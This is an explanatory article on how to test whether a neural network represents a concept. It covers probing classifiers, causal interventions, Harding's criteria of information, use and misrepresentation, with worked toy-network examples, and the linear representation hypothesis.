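# How to Test Whether a Neural Network Represents a Concept: Probes, Interventions and Formal Definitions

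## What it means to say that a network represents a concept

Conceptual interpretability is the study of which concepts a neural network represents and where in the network it represents them. A typical claim is that a language model's middle layers represent whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. People who make such claims can mean different things by "represent", and the claims are much easier to establish under some meanings than others.

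In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes several kinds of interpretability research, all of which try to explain what an AI system is doing in terms that humans can understand. Behavioural interpretability studies the system's inputs and outputs, while mechanistic interpretability studies its internal processes. Some mechanistic work looks for the algorithm that the system runs. Other mechanistic work, which Chalmers calls representational, looks for internal states that stand for things in the world. Conceptual interpretability is the part of representational work that tries to identify which concepts the system is using, such as *cat*, *plus*, *election* or *Golden Gate Bridge*. Chalmers also counts the formal framework in Harding's (2023) *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* as a sort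 of conceptual interpretability.

Chalmers draws the distinction because his own project, propositional interpretability, goes beyond concepts. He wants to determine which whole propositions a system represents and what attitude it takes to them, such as belief, desire or a degree of probability. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even knowing the full proposition wouldn't show whether the system treats it as a goal or as a description of the world. So evidence that a network represents danger doesn't settle whether the network treats the danger as present, absent or wanted.

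In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) use the related term "semantic interpretation" for the study of what properties a network learns to represent and how these contribute to its behaviour.

### Activations, probes and interventions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. The activation of a part of the network is the list of numbers, or vector, that it produces for one input. Activations generally change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

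Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, for each word or word-piece in its input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the stream as a shared channel. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result back, so the vector after layer ten is the original encoding of the word plus what those ten layers added. Researchers very often study activations taken from the residual stream.

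Picking an activation cuts the network in two. In Harding's notation the upstream system maps an input s to the activation h(s), and the downstream system maps h(s) to the output S(s). In this simple picture, everything the downstream system receives about the input comes through h(s). (A real transformer is leakier: information can also travel along the streams of the other words.)

In testing, a concept is a property of inputs that can take different values, such as grammatical number, which can be singular or plural. Formal definitions write this property as Z. Barez and colleagues define a concept more broadly, as a distinct and reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and they allow for concepts that humans have no words for. Such concepts may well matter to a network's computation, but methods that start from labeled examples can't test for them, because nobody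 can label examples of a property they can't describe.

A researcher can use the labels to train a probe, a separate classifier that takes the activation h(s) and returns a probability for each value of the concept. Training the probe does not change the network under study. If the probe predicts the concept well on inputs it did not train on, the concept is decodable from the activation.

In an intervention, the researcher stops the network partway, changes the activation, and lets the downstream system continue from the changed numbers. Millière and Buckner explain in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that this reasoning comes from the philosophy of science. On the interventionist account, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while every other variable stays fixed. Biologists reason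 this way when they knock out a gene to find out what it contributes. Neural networks are unusually easy to study this way because a researcher can run the same input twice and change a single number between runs.

### Two uses of "representation"

In machine learning, "representation" often just means any internal activation of the network. In this sense, there is nothing to test, because every network represents every input in every layer.

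Harding contrasts this with the sense used in the philosophy of cognitive science, where a representation helps explain what a system does. Such an explanation supports the counterfactual that the system would have failed at the task if it had not represented the property. Her example is BERT, a language model, judging whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher proposes that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. Harding expects any real explanation to be far messier, but the proposal can be true or false only if there is some fact about what it would take for BERT to represent a word's part of speech, and to represent it wrongly. People who call a model biased because it "represents doctors as male" rely on the same sense of the word.

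Researchers who use "representation" loosely may still be assuming its strict sense. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) suspect that researchers call activations representations because they assume activations do representational work.

There are positions in between. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort the uses of the word by how much each one demands:

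- Representation as information asks only that an internal state depend statistically on something in the world. By this standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement.
- Representation as usable asks that the information bear on the system's goals, or that it come in a format the rest of the system could exploit, or both. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but only further processing makes that identity easy to read off. The usual yardstick for an easy format is whether a linear decoder, one that just weights and adds the numbers, can recover the property.
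- Representation as used asks that the state actually have an effect downstream.

Baker and colleagues decline to rank these notions because, they say, different projects need different ones. Someone comparing the geometry of two networks, for example, may have no reason to ask about use. That seems right as a point about vocabulary, but anyone who wants to know why a network wrote "are" instead of "is" does have to ask about use, because a state with no effect on the verb can't explain which verb the network wrote.

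The information-only notion also cannot account for misrepresentation. The review gives the example of a person wearing prismatic glasses that flip the incoming image. The wearer reaches left for a cup on the right, which suggests that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is. Yet their internal states carry exactly as much information about the cup's position as anyone else's.

Much probing research has nonetheless relied on something close to this notion. Davies and Khakzar state the strong form of the assumption, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict that property from the model's activations. The survey by Barez and colleagues uses a stricter definition, in which a feature must be a structure in activation space that predicts the concept and is also causally relevant to it.

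### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" is itself ambiguous. A philosopher's forum post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects passages from well-known interpretability papers, some where the word means things inside the network, such as edge detectors in early layers, and others where it means things in the picture, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Philosophers call the internal item that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle, and the roads and rivers are the content.

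In a neural network, the vehicle might be a single neuron, a direction in activation space, or something more complicated. Harding takes it to be the whole pattern of activations across a task's inputs, rather than any single vector. This makes sense when the content is a property like grammatical number, because the activation for one sentence cannot show how the network treats singular and plural differently.

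Distinguishing content from vehicle also separates two research questions. The first is what a model represents, such as dogs or merely fluffy-looking things. The second is where and how the model represents it, which is a question about neurons, directions and layers. In a probing experiment, researchers fix the proposed content beforehand through the labels, then search for a vehicle. This order can lead them to misidentify the content. If every dog in the labelled pictures is fluffy, a probe for *dog* will score well on a network that only registers fluffiness.

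What makes an internal state represent one thing and not another is an old, unsettled question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a standard difficulty. Suppose a state usually occurs when a dog is in view, but a horse in poor light also triggers it. If the state means whatever causes it, then it means "dog, or horse in poor light", and its response to the horse was not an error. Part of the usual reply is to look at which systems use the state and what they do with it.

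Chalmers divides theories of content in a similar way. Information principles base a state's content on its upstream connections, such as a correlation with cats, while use principles base it on downstream effects, such as behaviour directed at cats. He reports that theorists increasingly appeal to both. In his account, researchers test for information by training a classifier on activations, and for use by altering an activation and watching the output. Harding's framework requires both information and use, and also requires that the system be able to misrepresent.

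### Decodable but idle

Millière and Buckner use an analogy to show the problem with relying on probing alone. If someone threw block letters that spell a word into a pond, an observer with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples. The ripples carry information about the word, but the pond doesn't represent it in any interesting sense. The decoding establishes only that the letters left traces and that the equipment was powerful enough to identify the letters from them.

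A probe relates to a network roughly as the apparatus relates to the pond. Upstream layers transform the input, and traces of many kinds of properties survive whether or not anything later depends on them. Unlike the pond, a network also has a downstream system, so it is an open question, for each decodable property, whether that system uses it.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied very small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets. Closing a bracket correctly requires identifying the most recently opened bracket that is still open. It doesn't strictly require the depth, meaning the number of brackets open at that point. A probe could still recover depth from the activations, and on the harder versions of the task its predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67. When the researchers removed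 the direction the probe had found, accuracy did not drop. When they blocked the attention link from the closing position to its matching opener, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 0.967, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Blocking a random link reduced it by 0.014.

This is among the clearest results of its kind, but it has limits. In additional tests, Sharma and colleagues found that the depth and distance directions help somewhat to determine where the attention goes. So the network can do without the depth direction, but it still makes some use of it. They also studied models with just two layers and one attention head per layer, on a task that depends on retrieving a single earlier symbol, which may favour the kind of mechanism they found.

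A poor probe score also doesn't prove that a part of the network is irrelevant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the image patches containing the objects, but altering those patches had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, altering the object patches did change the answer, although a probe recovered the count from them only weakly. A plausible reason is that each patch contributes local information about its own object, and attention gathers the total somewhere else. The middle-layer patches would then matter a great deal to the answer without containing the total that the probe was meant to read.

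*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar but less absolute split in a larger model, the open language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It took a probe that reads true versus false from the model and broke it down into many finer directions. The directions with the most weight in the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing directions that appeared in both groups flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for directions important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. So a successful probe can combine directions that strongly affect the answer with others that barely affect it, and its weights alone don't show which are which.

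### A network small enough to work by hand

An invented example makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose a network has to choose a singular or plural verb, and its activation at the chosen point is a pair of numbers, (x, y). Two probes read this activation. One predicts whether the subject is singular or plural, and the other predicts the tense of the sentence. Both use the sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. It maps 0 to 0.5, large positive numbers to values near 1, and large negative numbers to values near 0.

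The network comes in two versions, A and B. Their upstream systems are identical, so every input produces the same pair (x, y) in both, and the same two probes work for both. The versions differ only downstream, where A uses x to determine the verb and B uses y. The example input is a past-tense sentence with a plural subject, and its activation is (1, 1).

| Quantity | Formula | Value at (1, 1) |
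|---|---|---|
| Number probe, P(plural) | sigmoid(2x) | 0.88 |
| Tense probe, P(past) | sigmoid(2(0.6x + 0.8y)) | 0.94 |
| Network A, P(plural verb) | sigmoid(3x) | 0.95 |
| Network B, P(plural verb) | sigmoid(3y) | 0.95 |

Both probes classify the sentence correctly, and both networks very probably produce the correct verb. The number probe reads only x, which is also the only coordinate network A uses. In network B, x encodes the subject's number just as accurately and the probe decodes it with the same 0.88, but nothing downstream uses x. The tense probe reads both coordinates, so any change to x will also change its output.

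No probe at this point can distinguish A from B, because their activations there are the same for every input. Their outputs on this sentence don't distinguish them either. Telling them apart with this sentence requires changing x and checking whether the verb changes.

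## Three conditions for representation and how to test them

Networks A and B are easy to tell apart because anyone can read from their formulas which coordinate sets the verb. In a real network, nobody knows beforehand which numbers matter or what else a change to them will disturb. A test therefore needs rules about which changes count. Harding's framework supplies them. She asks when the pattern of activations h(D) represents a property Z. Here D is a task, meaning a finite set of inputs plus a measure of how good each output is, and h(D) is the set of activations those inputs produce. She proposes three criteria:

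- Information: h(D) bears information about Z.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform D.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activation h(s) to misrepresent Z for some input s in D.

### Where the criteria come from

Harding takes conditions for representation that philosophers of cognitive science already widely accept and works out how to test them on language models. Her main example of a theory that contains them is "varitel semantics", from the philosopher Nicholas Shea's book *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). On Shea's account, a system has representations when its internal states stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and interact in internal processes that serve some task or function. A task function is a fairly robust behaviour that natural selection or learning has stabilised.

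Harding's D serves as the task function. Information corresponds to Shea's requirement of correlation, and evidence of Use is a first step towards explaining why the system succeeds. Misrepresentation is meant to explain why it fails. An activation misrepresents an input when the downstream system, handling the activation in the usual way, processes the input as though it had a value it doesn't have.

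Unlike Shea, she stipulates the task, because it is unclear which process should fix a language model's task functions. The model is trained on one objective, often tuned further on another, and then performs tasks it picks up from examples in a prompt. Stipulating D also lets her set aside the symbol grounding problem, the question of whether a model's internal states mean anything independently of human interpretation. If they do, researchers still have to find out which features of the world the model represents, and if they don't, someone still has to explain why talk of representations is so useful for predicting and changing what models do.

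This makes the framework openly dependent on the researcher's interests. Frances Egan has raised a related objection to Shea's own theory, which Shea discusses in a reply to critics. She objects that his account contains an unrecognised pragmatic element and gives contents no explanatory role. Harding's version at least makes the pragmatic element explicit, since the researcher chooses the task and several thresholds.

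Harding calls the criteria building blocks of a theory of representation rather than necessary and sufficient conditions, because different theories will fill them in differently. Millière and Buckner make the stronger claim that mainstream theories require all three. This disagreement matters less for experiments than for philosophy, since Harding allows that experimenters can, in a wide range of cases, treat the criteria as crudely necessary and sufficient.

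Harding leaves out a part of Shea's theory that mostly concerns exactly what a state represents, such as whether it means "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light". Shea chooses between such candidates by asking which correlation plays an unmediated role in explaining the behaviour. Harding says that her own criteria do little to settle this kind of question.

### Information as a lower bound

Information is the easiest criterion to make precise. The entropy H of a probability distribution measures uncertainty in bits: minus the sum of p·log2(p) over the possible labels. A fifty-fifty choice has an entropy of 1 bit and a certainty has 0. The mutual information between the property and the activation is the uncertainty about Z that learning the activation removes:

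I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Nobody can calculate H(Z | h) directly for a real network, because that would require knowing the true probability of each label given each activation. A probe gets around this. Its expected cross-entropy loss, the usual penalty for assigning low probability to the right label, equals H(Z | h) plus a term for how far the probe's predictions are from those true probabilities. That extra term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same labels, D_KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p·log2(p/q), which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. So the loss can't be smaller than H(Z | h), and it follows that

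I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − expected loss of the probe

Suppose half the grammatical subjects in a task are plural, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe's expected loss is 0.2 bits, the mutual information is at least 0.8 bits. If 90% of the subjects are singular instead, H(Z) is only 0.47 bits, and the same loss implies a mutual information of at least 0.27 bits.

Harding accordingly defines a successful probe as one whose average loss on inputs kept out of its training is below some threshold, and says that h(D) bears information about Z if and only if one can find a successful probe. (Strictly, the guarantee concerns the expected loss, which the test inputs only estimate.)

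The bound works in only one direction, so a high loss does not show that the property is absent from the activations. The probe may just have been too weak or had too little data. Yonatan Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often take poor probe performance to mean that the property is absent.

Harding also argues that a successful probe meets Shea's requirement that a correlation be exploitable. For Shea, the correlation must hold across some region of cases, and for a single reason rather than by coincidence. The task D supplies the region, and success on unseen inputs is evidence against coincidence. This seems right, but success on unseen inputs doesn't rule out a confound like fluffiness in the dog pictures, which can be present in those inputs too.

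### Use, and the two conditions on an intervention

Harding proposes a counterfactual test for Use. The system uses the information that h(s) bears about Z if reducing that information, while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, would make the output worse. Both the intervention and the criterion for worse output need to be made more precise.

Mutual information describes how two quantities vary together, so a single fixed vector has no mutual information with anything. It can only be informative relative to some way of decoding it. Harding therefore measures the information in h(s) relative to a probe g, as −H(g(h(s))), the negative entropy of the probe's prediction. By this measure, h(s) has more information when the probe's prediction is more certain, even if the prediction is wrong.

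But the decoder that matters is the downstream system, and it contains no separable part that announces "plural". It handles many properties at once and only implicitly. Harding's solution is to treat probes as proxies for the ways in which the downstream system could decode the property, and to demand that the intervention work against all of them. An intervention a is a function that takes an activation and returns a changed one. It satisfies the *ablate* condition for Z if, for every successful probe g in the set of plausible proxies,

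H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

Leaving the activation "otherwise unchanged" is a problem because one vector can carry information about many properties. Harding's example is BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children [...] at us", where it correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". A researcher scrambles the information about grammatical number, predicts that BERT will now rate both verbs about equally, and turns out to be right. Yet the same intervention has also scrambled the sentence's parse, the record of which word depends on which, and the lost parse may be what confused BERT. The *control* condition guards against this kind of false positive. For a control property Y, meaning one that should stay as it was, every successful proxy probe for Y must make nearly the same prediction before and after:

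D_KL(g(h(s)) ‖ g(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0

A full ablate intervention for Z satisfies the ablate condition for Z and the control condition for every other property. Harding says the system uses the information on input s if and only if an ablate intervention degrades the output in an expected way.

Harding added the phrase "in an expected way" after the first version of the paper, from June 2023, which asked only that the output degrade. An anonymous referee suggested the difficulty. Suppose a model completes "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If ablating number moves these to 50% each, that is good evidence. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its output may well be worse by the task's measure, but it has kept the singular and changed the tense. Harding thinks unexpected degradation of this kind suggests the intervention broke the control condition.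 She recommends testing the intervention on inputs where Z couldn't matter, because a genuine ablate intervention shouldn't degrade the output there.

We can calculate all of this for the toy network. The example sentence has the activation (1, 1). Setting x to zero makes the number probe's prediction completely uncertain, but it also lowers the tense probe's output from 0.94 to 0.83, a divergence of about 0.08 bits. Raising y to 1.75 at the same time keeps the tense probe's output at 0.94, because 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4, which is the same weighted sum as before the intervention.

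| Quantity | At (1, 1) | At (0, 1.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Number probe, P(plural) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the number probe | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| Tense probe, P(past) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Network A, P(plural verb) | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Network B, P(plural verb) | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Network A can no longer select between a singular and a plural verb, as we would expect if it had lost the information about number. Network B's performance does not degrade. By this test, only A uses the information in x.

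### Why one probe is not enough

The verdict on B applies only to the information that the first probe reads. B sets the verb from y, so if B usually gets its verbs right across the task, y must track number as well. A second probe, sigmoid(2y), would therefore also be a successful number probe. Its entropy is 0.53 bits at (1, 1) and 0.19 bits at (0, 1.75). The intervention made this probe more certain of the plural, so with the second probe in the set, the intervention fails the ablate condition. B does use number, but gets it from y, so a researcher who had trained only the first probe might wrongly conclude that B doesn't use number.

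Harding requires the condition to hold for every plausible proxy to prevent false negatives like this. The same requirement prevents false positives in the control condition, where an intervention appears to leave a property unchanged only because the researcher happened to pick a probe that doesn't detect the damage.

Harding gives two constraints, drawn from practice, on which probes belong in the set. The Linearity Constraint admits only linear probes, which multiply the activation by a matrix and turn the resulting scores into probabilities. This constraint clearly suits a linear downstream system, and there is some evidence that even very non-linear networks decode many properties linearly. The Size Constraint excludes a probe if a smaller one of the same family does at least as well. Harding thinks both constraints can be overridden and leaves open exactly which probes belong. She expects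 theory and findings about particular models to refine the answer.

The choice of which decoders to include in the set is probably the weakest point in the framework. If the set is too small, the test misses some of the ways the network decodes the property. If it is too large, the intervention must also disrupt decoders the network could never implement, which is harder to do without disturbing other properties. Two careful researchers could disagree about which decoders to include and reach opposite conclusions from the same experiment.

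Treating probes as proxies for the downstream system clarifies an old debate about how powerful a probe should be. Activations preserve nearly everything about the input, so a sufficiently expressive probe can compute the property even if the network never does. Probes should therefore decode only in ways the downstream system plausibly could. Harding interprets control tasks, which test whether a probe can memorise random labels, as a way to rule out implausible proxies. This interpretation assumes that the downstream system doesn't decode by memorising, which may be a less safe assumption for properties of single words, since language models memorise a lot about particular words.

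Researchers can also use probes to locate information and so choose which layers to intervene on. Intervening on every layer takes a lot of work, particularly with many properties to control for. Weak probes often succeed only in a run of intermediate layers, which makes those layers good candidates. A probe can be useful for this without being a plausible proxy. For example, a researcher might use a very simple linear probe to choose a layer while suspecting that the network decodes the property there non-linearly.

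### Misrepresentation and its correction

If h(D) bears no information about Z, the network doesn't represent Z at all, so it can't misrepresent it. Misrepresentation requires that the information be present across the task but that, for one particular input, the downstream system treat the activation as indicating the wrong label. We have to infer how the system interprets an activation, just as we have to infer how it decodes one, so Harding uses proxies again. The system interprets h(s) as indicating a distribution q over labels if every successful proxy predicts q.

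A *modify* condition follows naturally. An intervention a satisfies it, for Z and a chosen target q, if it moves every successful proxy closer to q:

D_KL(q ‖ g(a(h(s)))) < D_KL(q ‖ g(h(s)))

A modify intervention must also satisfy the control condition for all other properties. Harding calls the intervention *correct* when its target is the true label, and h(s) misrepresents Z if and only if a correct intervention improves the output in an expected way. Misrepresentation is easiest to find among the system's failures, since an output that is already right has little room to improve.

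For BERT's mistake about "waltzes", the researcher would change the activation to shift the probes towards the label "noun", then check whether BERT gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical. If it does, the original activation misrepresented the word. Repeating this for each part of the model could also show where the mistake happens.

Another sentence with a plural subject has the activation (−0.5, 1) in the toy network. The number probe gives the plural a probability of only 0.27, and network A produces a plural verb with probability 0.18, so it will usually get the verb wrong. Moving the activation to (1, −0.125) raises the probe's probability to 0.88 and reduces its divergence from the true label from 1.90 bits to 0.18 bits. The tense probe's output stays at 0.73, because 0.6x + 0.8y equals 0.5 at both points. Network A's probability of a plural verb rises from 0.18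 to 0.95, so the original activation misrepresented the subject's number in that network.

In network B, the same change lowers the right verb from 0.95 to 0.41, because keeping the tense probe steady meant lowering y, which B depends on. So there was no misrepresentation in B, and the unexpected damage is the kind of warning sign Harding describes. A probe reading y would have revealed the problem earlier, because its prediction moved away from the plural. The intervention therefore didn't meet the modify condition for the wider set of probes.

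Researchers could try to avoid probes by swapping in the activation from a different sentence that has the right value of Z. Harding points out that this assumes the network represents the other sentence correctly, including the properties that should stay the same. This assumption is often reasonable. But to explain an error, researchers need to know what the network would have done if it had represented the original input correctly, and the swap only shows what it does when it represents that input as it did another one.

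The criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible, whereas the formal definition covers only actual cases. A network that never made a mistake on D could therefore satisfy the criterion even if no input satisfied the definition. A natural way to test whether misrepresentation is possible would be to apply a modify intervention towards a wrong label and check whether the output becomes wrong in the matching way.

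The most direct published criticism of the misrepresentation criterion comes from *Representation in large language models* (2025). The paper describes its account as largely complementary to Harding's, with a nearly identical information condition and two conditions, on behaviour and role, that are closely related to Use. But it has no misrepresentation criterion. Harding, following Shea, includes one because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. The paper replies that neither explains anything on its own, so the capacity to misrepresent shouldn't be part of a test for whether something is a representation.

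The criticism has some force against using Misrepresentation to decide what counts as a representation, especially since Harding herself says the criteria aren't necessary conditions. It is much weaker against the correct intervention, because making a wrong answer right by changing one property is evidence about a network, whatever role it plays in the definition. Dropping the criterion entirely would also leave the theory needing another way to distinguish a state that is wrong about the subject's number from a state that has nothing to do with number.

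### How close a real experiment can get

No experiment can check every plausible probe for every property. Harding treats her definitions as an ideal, and judges how strongly an experiment supports its conclusion by how closely it approximates that ideal. In the 2023 version she went further, claiming that whether a component represents a property is itself a matter of degree. In the later version she says instead that the support an experiment provides is a matter of degree, and that the threshold for calling something a representation depends on what the researcher wants to explain. The later position seems easier to defend, because an experiment can provide weak evidence of a representation even when the representation itself is not weak.

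Harding recommends sampling from the set of probes. The researcher trains several successful probes for each property and checks the conditions against each one, much as other machine learning researchers judge a model on a limited number of data splits. Training another probe takes little compute because the large network doesn't have to be run again. One way to produce a series of probes is iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes the information it found. Harding also mentions the "dropout probes" of Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), which are trained with random parts of the activation set to zero, so that a single probe has to learn several of the places where the information is held. Either method could have found the second number coordinate in the toy network, but neither can show that no other decoder remains to be found.

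The control condition has a similar problem, since nobody can list every property other than Z. Harding replies that any method that intervenes on activations faces this problem, and that her framework at least makes it easy to control for many properties. She suggests including extra controls when in doubt, because they do no harm and omitting a necessary one can invalidate the conclusion. The properties to include are those that appear in a plausible rival explanation of the behaviour. Some will match no human concept, and researchers would have to find these from the geometry of the activations or from what the inputs that excite a neuron have in common. Choosing the smallest change that meets the other conditions gives partial protection against properties nobody thought of.

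Small changes also help with the worry that one can't alter a shared vector for one property without altering it for others. The ablate condition requires only that entropy increase, not that the information disappear. In the toy network, both number probes become less certain only if x and y each move closer to zero, which must change the tense probe at least slightly. Moving from (1, 1) to (0.95, 0.95) satisfies the ablate condition for both number probes and changes the tense probe by less than 0.001 bits. The drawback is that the effect is much smaller, with network B going from 0.953 to 0.945. To interpret a shift that small, one needs to know what an arbitrary change of the same size would do. Harding suggests also using that comparison to judge the disturbance to control properties.

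It is harder to test which of two correlated concepts a network represents. In the toy example, if both x and y are positive for plural subjects, then so is 0.6x + 0.8y, and the tense probe can succeed only if plural sentences are mostly in the past tense, so that number and tense are correlated throughout the task. One remedy is to experiment on inputs that break the correlation, such as plural sentences in the present tense. If no intervention can separate the two properties, Harding is prepared to say that it is indeterminate which of them the network represents. That answer may not satisfy someone who wants to know whether a model is responding to a person's gender or to their job.

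Intervening on early layers raises a different problem because so much happens between the intervention and the output. Back-up mechanisms in later layers may compensate for the change and hide a real effect. The intervention may also push the activation far outside its normal range, and the resulting distortions can grow with each later layer. Millière and Buckner similarly require ruling out that the behaviour changed merely because the activations were unlike those from training. Even the move to (0, 1.75) would be suspect if y never went above 1.2 on real sentences.

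Harding suggests looking one layer ahead, treating each next layer as the downstream system and using the "logit lens" to check how the prediction at that layer changes. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to get the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Looking only one layer ahead should make effects easier to trace, but it changes the claim being tested. Evidence that layer six uses information about grammatical number from layer five doesn't show that the whole network uses it to choose a verb.

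*Representation in large language models* also objects to building the task into the criteria, because the claim that a network represents number only relative to a verb-agreement task is much less general than most people want and explains less. This objection is fair. A positive result on agreement doesn't guarantee that the same activations function the same way when the model translates or summarises, so a researcher who wants the general claim has to repeat the test on those tasks. But an effect on the output counts as degradation only relative to some measure of good performance, so a version of Use without a task would need another way to distinguish using the information from merely being affected by it.

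## Other formal definitions of a concept inside a network

Harding's criteria depend on the choice of task and probes, and researchers can disagree about both. Other formal definitions are based on the geometry of the activations, a philosophical theory of concepts, the state of the world that produced the data, or the role that beliefs play in a mind. They partly overlap with her criteria, but they can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same network.

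### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. For example, moving an activation one way would make it more plural, and moving it the opposite way would make it more singular. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

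*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) identifies three different claims that people were making when they used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". The first is that the differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen", all lie along the same line. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a fixed vector changes the concept without changing others. The paper gives a definition that connects all three at the final layer of a language model.

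At that layer, the model has turned the text so far into a vector λ, and it also has a vector γ(y) for every word y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). A concept is anything about the output that can change in isolation, and a researcher specifies it by listing counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely. For example, gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian aren't, because a word can't switch to both languages at once.

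A concept has a measuring direction γ̄ if, for every counterfactual pair, the difference between the two word vectors is a positive multiple of γ̄. The connection to probes takes one line of algebra:

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king")) = α(λ·γ̄)

Here α is a positive number that depends on the pair. The log-odds are therefore linear in λ, as they are for a linear probe, and the same direction works for every pair. Unlike a trained probe, this direction isn't affected by correlations in the data, such as French texts being mostly about men.

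The steering direction λ̄ comes from pairs of contexts instead, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Adding it to λ must raise the odds of the target value without changing any causally separable concept. In symbols, λ̄·γ̄ must be positive for the target concept and zero for the separable ones.

The toy network shows why measuring and steering usually need different directions. We can treat its probe weights, (1, 0) for number and (0.6, 0.8) for tense, as measuring directions. Adding (1, 0) to an activation would raise the number score, but it would also raise the tense score by 0.6. The steering direction for number has to be (1, −0.75), which leaves the tense score unchanged because 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0. The earlier ablation, from (1, 1) to (0, 1.75), moved the activation in the opposite direction, by (−1, 0.75).

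Park and colleagues connect the two directions with an inner product, which is a rule for calculating lengths and angles. Training doesn't determine which rule is right, because multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix and every λ by that matrix's inverse transpose changes the angles between word vectors without changing any output probability. The usual cosine similarity between two concept directions may therefore mean very little. Their *causal inner product* has the form u·(Mv), for some matrix M, and puts causally separable concepts at right angles. They prove that, given enough separable concepts, multiplying a measuring direction by M produces the steering direction. In the toy network, the matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125) turns (1, 0) into (1, −0.75), and it turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 1.25), which changes tense without changing number.

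To find M for a real model, Park and colleagues assume that knowing one concept's value for a random vocabulary word is little help in predicting the value of a separable concept. For example, knowing that a word is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption leaves one free parameter per dimension. They set all of these to 1, which gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors, but they acknowledge that they have no principle for this choice.

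They tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2. For each counterfactual pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how well the held-out pair lined up with it. Counterfactual pairs lined up much better than random pairs for every concept except thing⇒part. The French⇒Spanish direction also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the male⇒female direction didn't. When they added the male⇒female steering vector to the context "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" eventually fell out of the top five.

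This definition is met when all counterfactual pairs share a direction. Its main weakness is that the theorems hold only at the final layer, where a single linear step separates the activation from the output. That step also explains why measurement and use correspond so closely there. Most claims about concepts concern middle layers, where a network can carry information that later layers don't use, and Lee and colleagues warn against using the final-layer results to justify those claims. The definition also needs suitable pairs. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that it relies on pairs of single tokens and can't handle ambiguous contrasts, and they propose estimating directions from differences between activations instead. Park and three co-authors later extended the formalism to concepts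 with no natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025).

Some of the original evidence is also weaker than it first seemed. Park and colleagues found that most of the 27 directions were nearly orthogonal under their inner product, as the theory predicts. But random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the pattern appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. The alignment of held-out pairs is better evidence, because that test compared them with random pairs.

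### Concepts that are not single directions

Days of the week are the standard counterexample, because seven steps forward from Monday lead back to Monday, while steps forward along a straight line never return to the start. Lee and colleagues list studies that found circular arrangements for days and months in GPT2-small and Mistral 7B, spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition, and concentric layers for token position in a small recurrent network. Another study in their list found linear representations for relations that appear often in the training text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and CEO.

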